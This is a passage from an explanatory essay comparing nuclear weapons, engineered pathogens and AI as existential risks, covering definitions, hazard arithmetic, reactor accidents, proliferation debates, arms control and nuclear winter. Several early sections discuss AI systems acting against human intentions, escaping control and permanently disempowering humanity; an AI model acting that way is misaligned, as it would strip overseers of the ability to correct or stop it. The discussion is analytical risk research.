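# Nuclear Technology, Synthetic Biology and Artificial Intelligence as Existential Risks: Which Dangers Are Near-Term and Which Are Long-Run

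## What is being compared, and two meanings of near-term and long-run

Nuclear technology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) are the three technologies that researchers most often name as possible causes of human extinction. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* describes an academic field that treats nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI as one class of problem, alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes and extreme climate change. These risks are grouped together because their worst cases are so severe. The three technologies have little else in common, though each is largely peaceful with a dangerous part.

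### The three technologies

Nuclear technology obtains energy from the nuclei of atoms. A power reactor uses a controlled chain reaction to release the energy slowly, as heat that drives a turbine; an accident can contaminate a region with radioactive material. A nuclear weapon releases its energy in an instant. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), estimated that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles. Blast and radiation would kill people near the targets. The main threat to everyone else is nuclear winter, a global cooling that would follow if fires after a nuclear war lifted enough soot into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun for years.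 On a list of existential risks, "nuclear technology" therefore means large numbers of nuclear weapons.

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, genomes or whole organisms. Gene editing is narrower and changes chosen places in an existing genome, for instance with the molecular tool CRISPR. Much gene editing carries no danger of contagion. When a doctor edits a patient's blood cells to treat an inherited disease, for example, the altered cells stay in that patient. The existential worry concerns engineered pathogens, which are disease-causing organisms or viruses that people have altered or built, because these can copy themselves and spread. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in the literature review *Extinction of the human species*, notes that advances in biology are lowering the cost, expertise and equipment that dangerous work requires, and might in future give small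 groups catastrophic capabilities. The review also covers mirror bacteria, organisms whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of all existing life and which might therefore evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one, but in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards them.

Today's AI programs learn patterns from large amounts of data and then write text, produce images, generate computer code or carry out tasks with other software. People already use them to spread misinformation (false or misleading content, whatever the intent). Arguments about extinction usually concern a system that outperforms people at most tasks, commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI). ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three routes from AI to global catastrophe. People could use AI to fight more destructive wars, AI could make dangerous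 science advance too fast for governments to keep up, or people could lose control of an AGI. Only the last route needs an AGI, and it is also the one the literature ties most directly to extinction.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), describes systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The *Playbook* notes that this wording could cover a range of outcomes, up to human extinction.

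### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

Extinction is the death of all humans. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A global catastrophe is an event or process that kills more than 10% of all people within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. Writers often use these terms interchangeably, which causes problems because a global catastrophe isn't necessarily existential, and an existential catastrophe could happen without killing anyone.

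ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, most of them far from any explosion. Another team of modellers expects much less soot and a milder outcome. Even under the grimmer estimate, some 3 billion people would survive. That death toll would be far more than enough to count as a global catastrophe, but whether the war would also be an existential one depends on what the survivors manage to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its usual definition, and in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) thinks that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse of civilization. Anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent therefore needs to explain why recovery would fail.

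Bostrom also repeats Derek Parfit's thought experiment comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was larger, because only the war with no survivors prevents all later human history. How much that should count depends on the value of future generations, but the distinction between the two wars holds whatever that value is.

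AI, by contrast, could cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists permanent disempowerment as an endpoint separate from extinction and irreversible collapse. In this outcome, humanity loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic means of regaining it, though people might go on living in comfort. The paper adds that handing decisions to machines is not disempowerment as long as people can still revise the arrangement. Disempowerment is therefore existential only if it is permanent, which is very hard to establish in advance.

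Extinction can even happen without a global catastrophe as defined above. If people stopped being able to have children, the species would die out without a five-year period of mass killing.

Forecasters also consider catastrophe more likely than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports on a 2022 tournament in which the median domain expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) put them at 9% and 1%. The tournament counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction.

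Authors set very different thresholds for "catastrophe". Those that ÓhÉigeartaigh collects include 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the deaths of 10% of the world's population, which is roughly eighty times as many people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses several million deaths. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 and 100 million people, or 1–5% of humanity, so it meets the lower thresholds but not the 10% one. Authors also disagree about whether existential risks count as catastrophic. *Dimensional Characterization* treats them as a subset of catastrophic risks, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for disasters from which recovery remains possible. Readers therefore need to know which definition an author used to interpret a stated probability of "catastrophe".

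*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the same loose usage on both sides of the AI debate. One of its examples is the AI executive Aidan Gomez, who used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. The paper proposes to read existential risk primarily as extinction risk. That would be tidier, but it would draw attention away from permanent disempowerment, which is a large part of what worries people about AI.

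### When a harm could arrive, and how long it lasts

When a harm could arrive and how long its effects would last are separate questions, and treating "existential" as a synonym for "long-term" confuses them. An existential loss is permanent by definition, but it could begin at any time. Nuclear war is a near-term danger in the sense that it could start today, with warheads already on alert, but its effects might last for decades or be permanent.

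It is clearer to use "near-term" and "long-run" only for when a danger arrives. A near-term hazard could do harm with technology that exists now or that people expect within a few years. A long-run hazard either depends on technology that nobody has built yet or builds up over decades. For duration, "temporary" and "permanent" are enough.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the ways in which researchers on AI and society use the labels and found four dimensions bundled together:

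- capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether it is with immediate effects on society or with effects much further in the future;
- certainty: how well anyone understands the problem, as against how speculative it is;
- extremity: whether to look at harms of every size or to give priority to the very large ones.

Each is a matter of degree, and authors switch between them without saying so. One guide that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote defines near-term issues by date, as those society faces today, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Under such mixed definitions, a problem that involves present technology but has lasting effects can fail to fit the usual picture of either. Their examples are current algorithms that entrench inequality for generations and data-intensive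 applications that slowly change what people expect of privacy. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* makes a related case for studying the next 5 to 15 years, a range close enough to current trends to allow preparation and far enough off that the effects are not yet fixed.

Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote only about AI, but their dimensions also apply to the other technologies. Nuclear war involves existing capabilities and extreme harm, but its certainty is mixed because climate modellers disagree about the soot it would produce, though the warheads clearly exist. Mirror bacteria would require capabilities that do not exist. Misinformation is already here, but people disagree about how extreme and lasting its damage is. Loss of control over AI ranks high on extremity and low on certainty. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that a rapidly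 growing number of research leaders consider AGI feasible in the coming decades or even years, while many others think a disaster from it highly unlikely. If AGI is only years away, loss of control belongs among the near-term hazards, regardless of how people classified it in 2020.

Confusion over the labels has muddled debate. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never relied on their coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the disagreement is really about whether working on the problem today is important and likely to achieve anything. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (Broad and Metz, 2026), Etzioni says "we are very far away" and that he worries more about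 a virus killing millions than about an AI escaping and doing so. He may well be right about that, but millions of deaths fall far short of extinction, so someone could agree with him and still consider AI the greater existential risk.

### Annual hazard, and why the horizon matters

Arithmetic can make the question of arrival more exact. The annual hazard of an event is the probability that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose that the hazard stays at p every year. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. What remains is the chance that the event happens at some point in those n years:

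1 − (1 − p)^n

For a small p and a short span, the result is close to n times p. Over longer spans it falls below n times p, because a year adds to the total only if the event has not yet occurred.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. Applying the formula gives a risk of less than about 1 in 8,700 over a century. Seth Baum, a risk researcher, cautions that the record predates modern civilization and leaves out how a natural shock could interact with its fragile systems.

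New technologies have much shorter records. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, 81 years ago. If the annual chance of use had been 0.1% throughout, the chance of 81 years without use would have been about 92%. At 1% a year, it would have been about 44%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure, although the two annual figures differ tenfold.

In an invented example, hazard A carries a risk of 0.1% a year from now on. Hazard B carries no risk for ten years, because the technology behind it does not exist yet, and a risk of 0.2% a year after that.

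| Years from now | Chance that A has happened | Chance that B has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1% | 0% |
| 20 | about 2% | about 2% |
| 30 | about 3% | about 3.9% |
| 75 | about 7.2% | about 12.2% |

Only A is a danger in the next decade, but B is the more likely of the two over the next 75 years, to roughly 2100. Two people who agree on every number can therefore rank the hazards in opposite orders if they plan for different periods. Work on safeguards against B may need to start now, despite the ten-year delay, because they may take that long to build.

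Unlike A, real hazards change over time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and SIPRI expects the long decline in the number of warheads to reverse. When p changes from year to year, the chance of escape over the whole period is the product of each year's chance of escape. The formula also doesn't distinguish a catastrophe that leaves survivors from one that leaves none.

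### Four views on priority

People differ on more than time horizon. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that a central cause of the split among AI researchers is the tension between prioritizing problems that are certain and problems that are extreme. They also point to moral disagreements, such as whether people alive today or the worst off have a special claim. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps individual speakers' arguments about AI risk. It finds five who hold that threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens outweigh an AI takeover, and others who complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from more concrete harms.

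There are four common views on which danger should take priority. Those who put nuclear war first point out that thousands of weapons already exist and that a few leaders could use them at short notice. Those who put engineered pathogens first argue that a contagious agent needs no arsenal and that the ability to make one is spreading. Those who put loss of control over AI first argue that a system more capable than its makers could irreversibly end human influence. Those who put present AI harms first hold that misinformation and similar problems are already harming people and deserve attention ahead of disasters that may never happen.

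Part of the disagreement arises because the technologies differ in the kind of evidence available. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, all research on human extinction faces at least one of three difficulties: some events are extremely rare, some developments have no precedent, and some scenarios involve several interacting dangers. Present AI harms are better documented. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that the AI Incident Database contains more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Those cases show that AI systems fail, but not that people could permanently lose control of one.

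| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Nine states | States with laboratories; in future perhaps small groups | Today's systems: almost anyone. An AGI: at first, whoever builds it |
| Do the means exist now? | Yes, with some warheads on high alert | In part: scientists can alter pathogens, but nobody has shown one that could kill everyone | For misinformation and misuse, yes. For permanent loss of control, only with more capable systems |
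| How the harm spreads | Blast, fire and fallout, then possibly soot, cold and famine | Infection from host to host; possibly the loss of crops | Copied software, networks and delegated decisions; also through war or dangerous biology |
| What kind of evidence there is | Two bombed cities, weapons tests, and climate models that disagree | Natural epidemics, past weapons programmes and expert judgement | Recorded incidents for present harms; theory and expert judgement for extinction |

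## Nuclear power: accidents, attacks on reactors and the route to weapons

Civil nuclear energy is not itself an existential risk. Its worst accidents have killed dozens of people quickly and perhaps thousands over the following decades, and have forced the evacuation of districts rather than whole countries. It contributes to existential risk indirectly, because the plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel can also produce the material for a bomb.

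### What a reactor accident can do

A nuclear bomb needs a chain reaction that multiplies within about a millionth of a second, in nearly pure uranium or plutonium that holds together long enough for much of it to split. Most power reactors run on uranium in which only 3–5% of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that splits readily. The rest is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a fast chain reaction to continue. These reactors work only because water or graphite slows the neutrons between one split and the next. If the power surges, heat breaks the fuel apart and ends the reaction long before it can release energy comparable to a bomb's.

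Steam and hydrogen explosions can still wreck a nuclear plant. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, a power surge rapidly boiled the cooling water, and the steam burst the reactor. Its graphite burned for days. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, in March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the backup power for the cooling pumps. The chain reactions had already stopped, but the fragments of split atoms in the fuel kept giving off heat as they decayed, about 6–7% of full power at shutdown and under 1% a day later. Without cooling, this heat melted the fuel. Hydrogen from the overheated metal around the fuel then exploded and wrecked the buildings.

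The isotopes that escape most easily from a melted core include iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and has a half-life of eight days, and caesium-137, which stays in soil and has a half-life of 30 years. Wind can carry both across a continent, but they become less concentrated as they spread. Instruments in Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout within two days, while the zone that the Soviet authorities evacuated first had a radius of 30 kilometres.

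According to *The Chernobyl accident*, by the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), 30 workers died within a few weeks, and the authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in 1986 and relocated some 220,000 more in later years. A background document from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) quotes UNSCEAR's count of 134 cases of acute radiation sickness, 28 of them fatal. Among the general public, the clearest effect is thyroid cancer. UN News' *One in four thyroid cancer cases registered near Chernobyl site* (2018) gives about 20,000 cases by 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and UNSCEAR thinks radiation probably caused a quarter of them. Few of those patients have died.

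Estimates of the eventual death toll vary much more. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of UN agencies and governments, projected up to several thousand fatal cancers among the most exposed people, of whom perhaps 100,000 would die of cancer anyway. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated up to 9,000 in a larger population, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*. Nobody can check these figures by counting deaths, because the extra cancers look like any others and are too few to stand out.

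Projections therefore rely on the linear no-threshold assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose and no dose is entirely safe. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* calls this a prudent assumption for planning and cites a fatal cancer risk of 5% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. If a million people each receive a hundredth of a sievert, the predicted toll is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 500 deaths. If doses that small are harmless, the toll is zero. Including another ten million people who each receive a tenth of that dose doubles the predicted total. Most of the disagreement about Chernobyl comes from choices like these. Baverstock and Williams also argue that the focus on thyroid cancer has diverted attention from other possible effects, so the actual harm could exceed the official figures.

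Fukushima released less radioactive material, and nobody died of acute radiation sickness. The UN committee's 2021 report found no health damage among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation. WHO's 2013 assessment estimated that the largest relative increase in cancer risk would be for thyroid cancer among girls exposed as infants in the worst-affected places, whose lifetime risk would rise from about 0.75% to 1.25%. Displacement did more harm than the radiation. More than 150,000 people moved out, and the prefecture attributes some 2,300 deaths, mostly of old people, to the hardships that followed.

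Coal is much deadlier than nuclear power per unit of electricity. In a 2007 article in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson traced pollution from European power stations to the people who breathed it, applied death rates from epidemiology and added deaths from accidents. They estimated about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, with a range for air pollution of roughly 6 to 98, and about 0.07 for nuclear power. A cruder calculation gives a similar result for nuclear power. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so WHO's 9,000 deaths and Fukushima's 2,300 come to 0.11 deaths per terawatt-hour. Even with ten times as many cancer deaths, the rate would be under 1.

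### Reactors in war zones

These averages come almost entirely from peacetime. Russian forces have held the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, Europe's largest, since the first weeks of the full-scale invasion in 2022. The plant no longer generates electricity but still needs it to cool its fuel. Ten power lines served the plant before the war, and it now depends on one, according to The Insider's *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* (2026).

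That line failed on 25 November 2026. According to the IAEA's latest statement, relayed in Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026), four emergency diesel generators started, and the operators then stopped two and turned off the heating to save fuel. The agency estimates that the diesel would last more than ten days at that load, and it is trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire for repairs. Fighting had already destroyed equipment that engineers repaired during the eighth ceasefire.

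This was the 28th complete loss of outside power. The IAEA's *Update 348* (2026) had counted the 15th on 26 April. Losses became more frequent, going from about one every three months to one every 16 days. The main reassurance is that all six reactors have long been shut down and cold. They still need cooling, but there is much less heat to remove and more time to restore power after a failure.

An operating reactor has less safety margin than one that is shut down. Iran's only nuclear power plant, at Bushehr, was running when four projectiles landed on or near the site in March and April 2026. The Whistler's *IAEA Urges Restraint After Repeated Strikes Near Iran Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that a fragment killed a guard but radiation stayed normal. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that serious damage there could cause a major radiological accident reaching beyond Iran.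 In July he said the agency had neither observed nor confirmed a direct attack on the plant, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear power plants unacceptable* (2026). On 17 May a drone set fire to a generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, and one of the plant's four units had to rely on diesel power. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) reports that an agency mission later judged the response effective.

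So far these attacks have caused no serious release, but repeated near misses are poor evidence that the next strike will be harmless. It is more informative to estimate an upper bound. If each of the world's roughly 440 power reactors had its own Chernobyl, with 9,000 eventual cancer deaths each, about 4 million people would die over several decades. That would be an enormous disaster, but it is 0.5% of the 800 million deaths that define a global catastrophe. Crowded surroundings or failed evacuations could multiply the toll several times and still leave it well below that threshold.

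### Waste: very long-lived and still local

Spent fuel lasts far longer than any accident. It contains plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years, and takes on the order of 100,000 years to become no more radioactive than the ore it came from. This long duration does not by itself make nuclear waste an existential risk.

The harm from spent fuel has no obvious way to spread, however. The fuel is a solid ceramic in metal tubes, it does not copy itself as a virus does, and after cooling for some years it needs no pumps to keep it from melting. A leaking underground store could contaminate groundwater and the people who drink it, perhaps for millennia, but people elsewhere would be unaffected. Long-lived substances are also less radioactive, atom for atom, because they decay slowly. On any given day, an atom of iodine-131 is about a million times more likely to decay than an atom of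 plutonium-239, so the substances that are most radioactive in the first weeks are also the first to disappear. Plutonium remains dangerous to anyone who inhales it, and future generations may resent having to guard it, but permanent damage to one valley would not change humanity's prospects.

### The route from fuel to weapons

Plutonium matters much more as bomb material than as waste. Every uranium-fuelled reactor makes some, and a reprocessing plant can extract it from the spent fuel, either to recycle it or to build weapons. The other route to a bomb is to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes enrichment and reprocessing technology as the technical chokepoint on the way to a bomb, and the United States has long tried to keep even close partners from getting it.

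The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, and most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb comes early. Natural uranium contains about one atom of uranium-235 in 140. At 4.5%, the level of the Russian-made fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor, the ratio is one in 22, so enrichment has already removed most of the unwanted atoms. At 60% the ratio is one in 1.7, and at the 90% usual for weapons it is one in 1.1.

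Iran had enriched uranium to 60% before Israel and the United States bombed its facilities in June 2025. Its stock of about 440 kilograms would in theory be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further, according to IAEA estimates reported by Shorouk News (2026). In November 2026, IAEA Director General Grossi said that inspectors had been unable to keep track of the material for about 18 months and had access only to the Bushehr power station (*UAEA Genel Direktörü Grossi, İran nükleer programında müzakerelere dönüş çağrısı yaptı*, 2026).

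There is a long-standing dispute over whether power programmes in general lead to weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied agreements for one country to help another with civil nuclear technology. He concluded that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a power reactor, makes the recipient more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. The skills carry over to weapons work, and a civil programme gives a country a respectable reason to buy sensitive equipment.

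Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that nuclear energy programmes make countries more technically capable of building weapons but argues that they also create political obstacles. Foreign suppliers, inspectors and intelligence agencies watch them closely. A country that imports its fuel also has more to lose from sanctions. Israel, North Korea and, after 1981, Iraq all pursued weapons through largely secret facilities instead. Miller tested the argument by checking, for each year from 1954 to 2000, whether each country had a power reactor and whether it then began to pursue weapons. His percentages are based on few cases, and the last column of the table gives the counts calculated from them.

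| Definition of an energy programme | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme, without one | With one | Starts without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operating | 0.25% | 0.17% | 14 / 1 |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% | 11 / 4 |

Countries that build reactors also tend to be rich and industrial, which may explain why the second row looks bad for nuclear energy. After Miller controls for this, the odds are about 1.4 times as high with a nuclear energy programme as without one, and the difference is not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven.

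There are too few cases to rule out a moderate effect. If the true ratio were 1.4 and the starting rate 0.2% a year, the chance that a country began a weapons programme within 50 years would rise from about 10% to 13%. Miller did not find that nuclear power makes a country less likely to seek the bomb, though some advocates have cited him as proof that it does. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, rightly objects to this.

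The two studies also measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. His result could therefore reflect what countries learn when they seek nuclear help, or what they already intend, while Miller's result is about what happens once they build power stations. Together, the studies suggest that a power reactor running on imported fuel under inspection adds little to the danger, and that policy should focus on who can enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel.

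### What the new reactors change

In September 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the United States aims to add 300 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050 (Dünya, *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*, 2026). That would roughly quadruple its current capacity. Some of the demand for nuclear power comes from data centres. Google agreed in October 2025 to buy power from a reactor in Iowa that its owner plans to restart, and Meta signed contracts in January 2026 that include reactors of new designs.

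More reactors mean more chances of an accident. Chernobyl and Fukushima happened within roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one major accident per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 300 additional large reactors would have a major accident about every 33 years. Newer designs should be safer than Chernobyl's Soviet graphite reactor, but the additional reactors are only a target for 2050 and are far from finished.

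Proliferation risk depends more on where reactors are built and what fuel they use than on how many there are. A power station in Iowa cannot create a new nuclear-armed state, since the United States already has thousands of warheads. Building reactors in America might even help limit proliferation elsewhere. Miller warns in a policy brief for the Belfer Center (2017) that a shrinking American industry has less influence over other countries' nuclear programmes. However, several of the new designs need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%. If they sell well abroad, more countries may want plants that can enrich to those levels, which would be closer to producing weapons material than the plants that supply today's reactors.

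## The case for putting nuclear war first

Those who put nuclear war first, including the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and many arms-control scholars, point out that the weapons already exist, that crews could launch some of them within minutes, and that officers have come close to using them by mistake. Starting a nuclear war requires only a decision, possibly a mistaken one, while a pathogen able to kill billions or an AI system beyond human control would require further technical steps.

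Another reason to put nuclear war first is that anyone who wants to lower the risk can draw on methods that have worked before. Governments own the weapons and have already cut their stockpiles from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to some 12,000 now.

### Arsenals without a treaty

States had about 4,012 warheads deployed with missiles and aircraft in January 2026, around 100 more than a year earlier, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Part of that increase comes from a reassessment of Russian deployments rather than from new weapons. Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads, the United States about 3,700 and China about 620, and the other six nuclear states have roughly a thousand between them. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads.

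Nearly all the warheads on high alert are Russian or American. Missiles in fixed silos are easy targets, so each side wants to be able to launch them before an incoming attack lands. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries. Once officers have detected an attack and checked the warning, a president might have ten minutes or less to decide, and that deadline could turn a false alarm into a war. China has traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which makes launching on a false alarm much harder. Kristensen and Korda think it may now have deployed a few warheads, perhaps up to 34.

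New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic (roughly, long-range) warheads each and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Those six months have passed, and in December Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the central limits, and that there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China.

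Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

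The end of the limits does not necessarily make war more likely by itself. Russia and the United States could already destroy each other's cities, and extra warheads add little to that ability. The more immediate problem is that the two sides no longer tell each other what they have deployed, so planners may assume the worst. Both countries can also put more warheads on missiles they already have, and SIPRI expects both to deploy more in the coming years. American supporters of an increase point to China, which already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. But even if China had 1,000 warheads by 2030, its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of Russia's or America's.

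Other states are moving the same way. France has ordered an increase in its warheads and, like Britain, will no longer publish the size of its arsenal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have given up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of disarmament by those that have them. In May 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference for the third time in a row.

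### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known expression of this view is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 the board that sets it moved the hands four seconds forward, to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been. The board's statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), cites three conflicts in 2025 that could have escalated. Russia made thinly veiled nuclear threats over Ukraine, India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours in May, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June. The statement also cites China's growing arsenal, the approaching end of New START, a possible return to explosive testing and American plans for a missile-defence system called Golden Dome. A missile shield can fuel an arms race because an opponent may build more missiles to get through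 it.

The Doomsday Clock is most useful as a record of whether a group of informed people thinks the danger to the world is growing or shrinking. Its setting is not a probability, and it reflects climate change, mirror life, AI and the rise of autocracy as well as nuclear weapons. It also changes too rarely to follow a crisis. The hands stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

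### Two near misses

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the western Atlantic and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the message apparently never reached the crew. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down and some compartments were hotter than 45°C. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear-armed torpedo.

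According to Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on B-59, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer also on board, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other veterans dispute parts of Orlov's account, including how close Savitsky came to firing.

The second case began just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The computer system reported one missile launch from an American base and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than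 five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the alarm. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for the radars.

Arms-control scholars conclude from such cases that luck has played a large part in the absence of nuclear war. Defenders of nuclear deterrence reply that a sceptical officer is part of a warning system, and that fear of retaliation makes everyone reluctant to fire. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 supports both views. India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI, yet both governments took steps to avoid escalation.

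If near misses are the main way a nuclear war could start, the annual hazard is roughly the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that any one ends in nuclear use. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a study by Patricia Lewis and colleagues for the London think tank Chatham House, described 13 cases since 1962. Spread over the 81 years since 1945, that is about 0.16 near misses a year. If each case has the same chance q of ending in nuclear use, the chance that all 13 end safely is (1 − q)^13.

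| Chance that one near miss ends in nuclear use (q) | Chance that all 13 end safely | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 0.16% |
| 5% | 51% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 5.5% | 3.2% |

Thirteen near misses that ended safely are evidence against a q of 20% but barely help distinguish 1% from 5%. They also do little to lower the upper limit on the annual hazard, because 81 years without nuclear use already make a hazard above about 3.6% unlikely. Governments have probably kept other incidents secret, but finding those would not necessarily raise the estimate. Each of them also ended safely, so counting them would mean a higher rate of near misses but a lower q. Near misses are better evidence of how a war could start, for instance through a lost message or a badly designed sensor, and so of what to fix.

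### From burning cities to famine

Blast, burns and fallout could kill hundreds of millions of people in a large nuclear war. The claim that billions would die depends on nuclear winter, which scientists first modelled in the early 1980s.

The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites dry material kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. With enough fuel and suitable weather, these fires can merge into a firestorm, as they did at Hiroshima. A firestorm draws in air from all sides and drives a column of hot smoke upwards.

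The mass of soot depends on the area that burns, the fuel on each square metre and the share of that fuel that becomes soot. Suppose a fire burns 13 square kilometres, about the area destroyed in Hiroshima, with 100 kilograms of fuel on each square metre. That is 1.3 million tonnes of fuel. If 2% of it becomes soot, one fire produces 26,000 tonnes and a hundred such fires produce 2.6 million tonnes.

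How long the soot lasts depends on how high it rises. Rain and contact with the ground remove most soot from the lowest 10 to 15 kilometres of the atmosphere within days or weeks. Soot can stay for years in the stratosphere above, where there is almost no rain. Sunlight can also carry soot higher by heating the dark particles and the air around them, which then rises. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 climbed from about 12 to 23 kilometres this way over two months. In the example, about 2 million tonnes of soot would remain aloft if 80% of it got above the rain, compared with 0.13 million tonnes if only 5% did.

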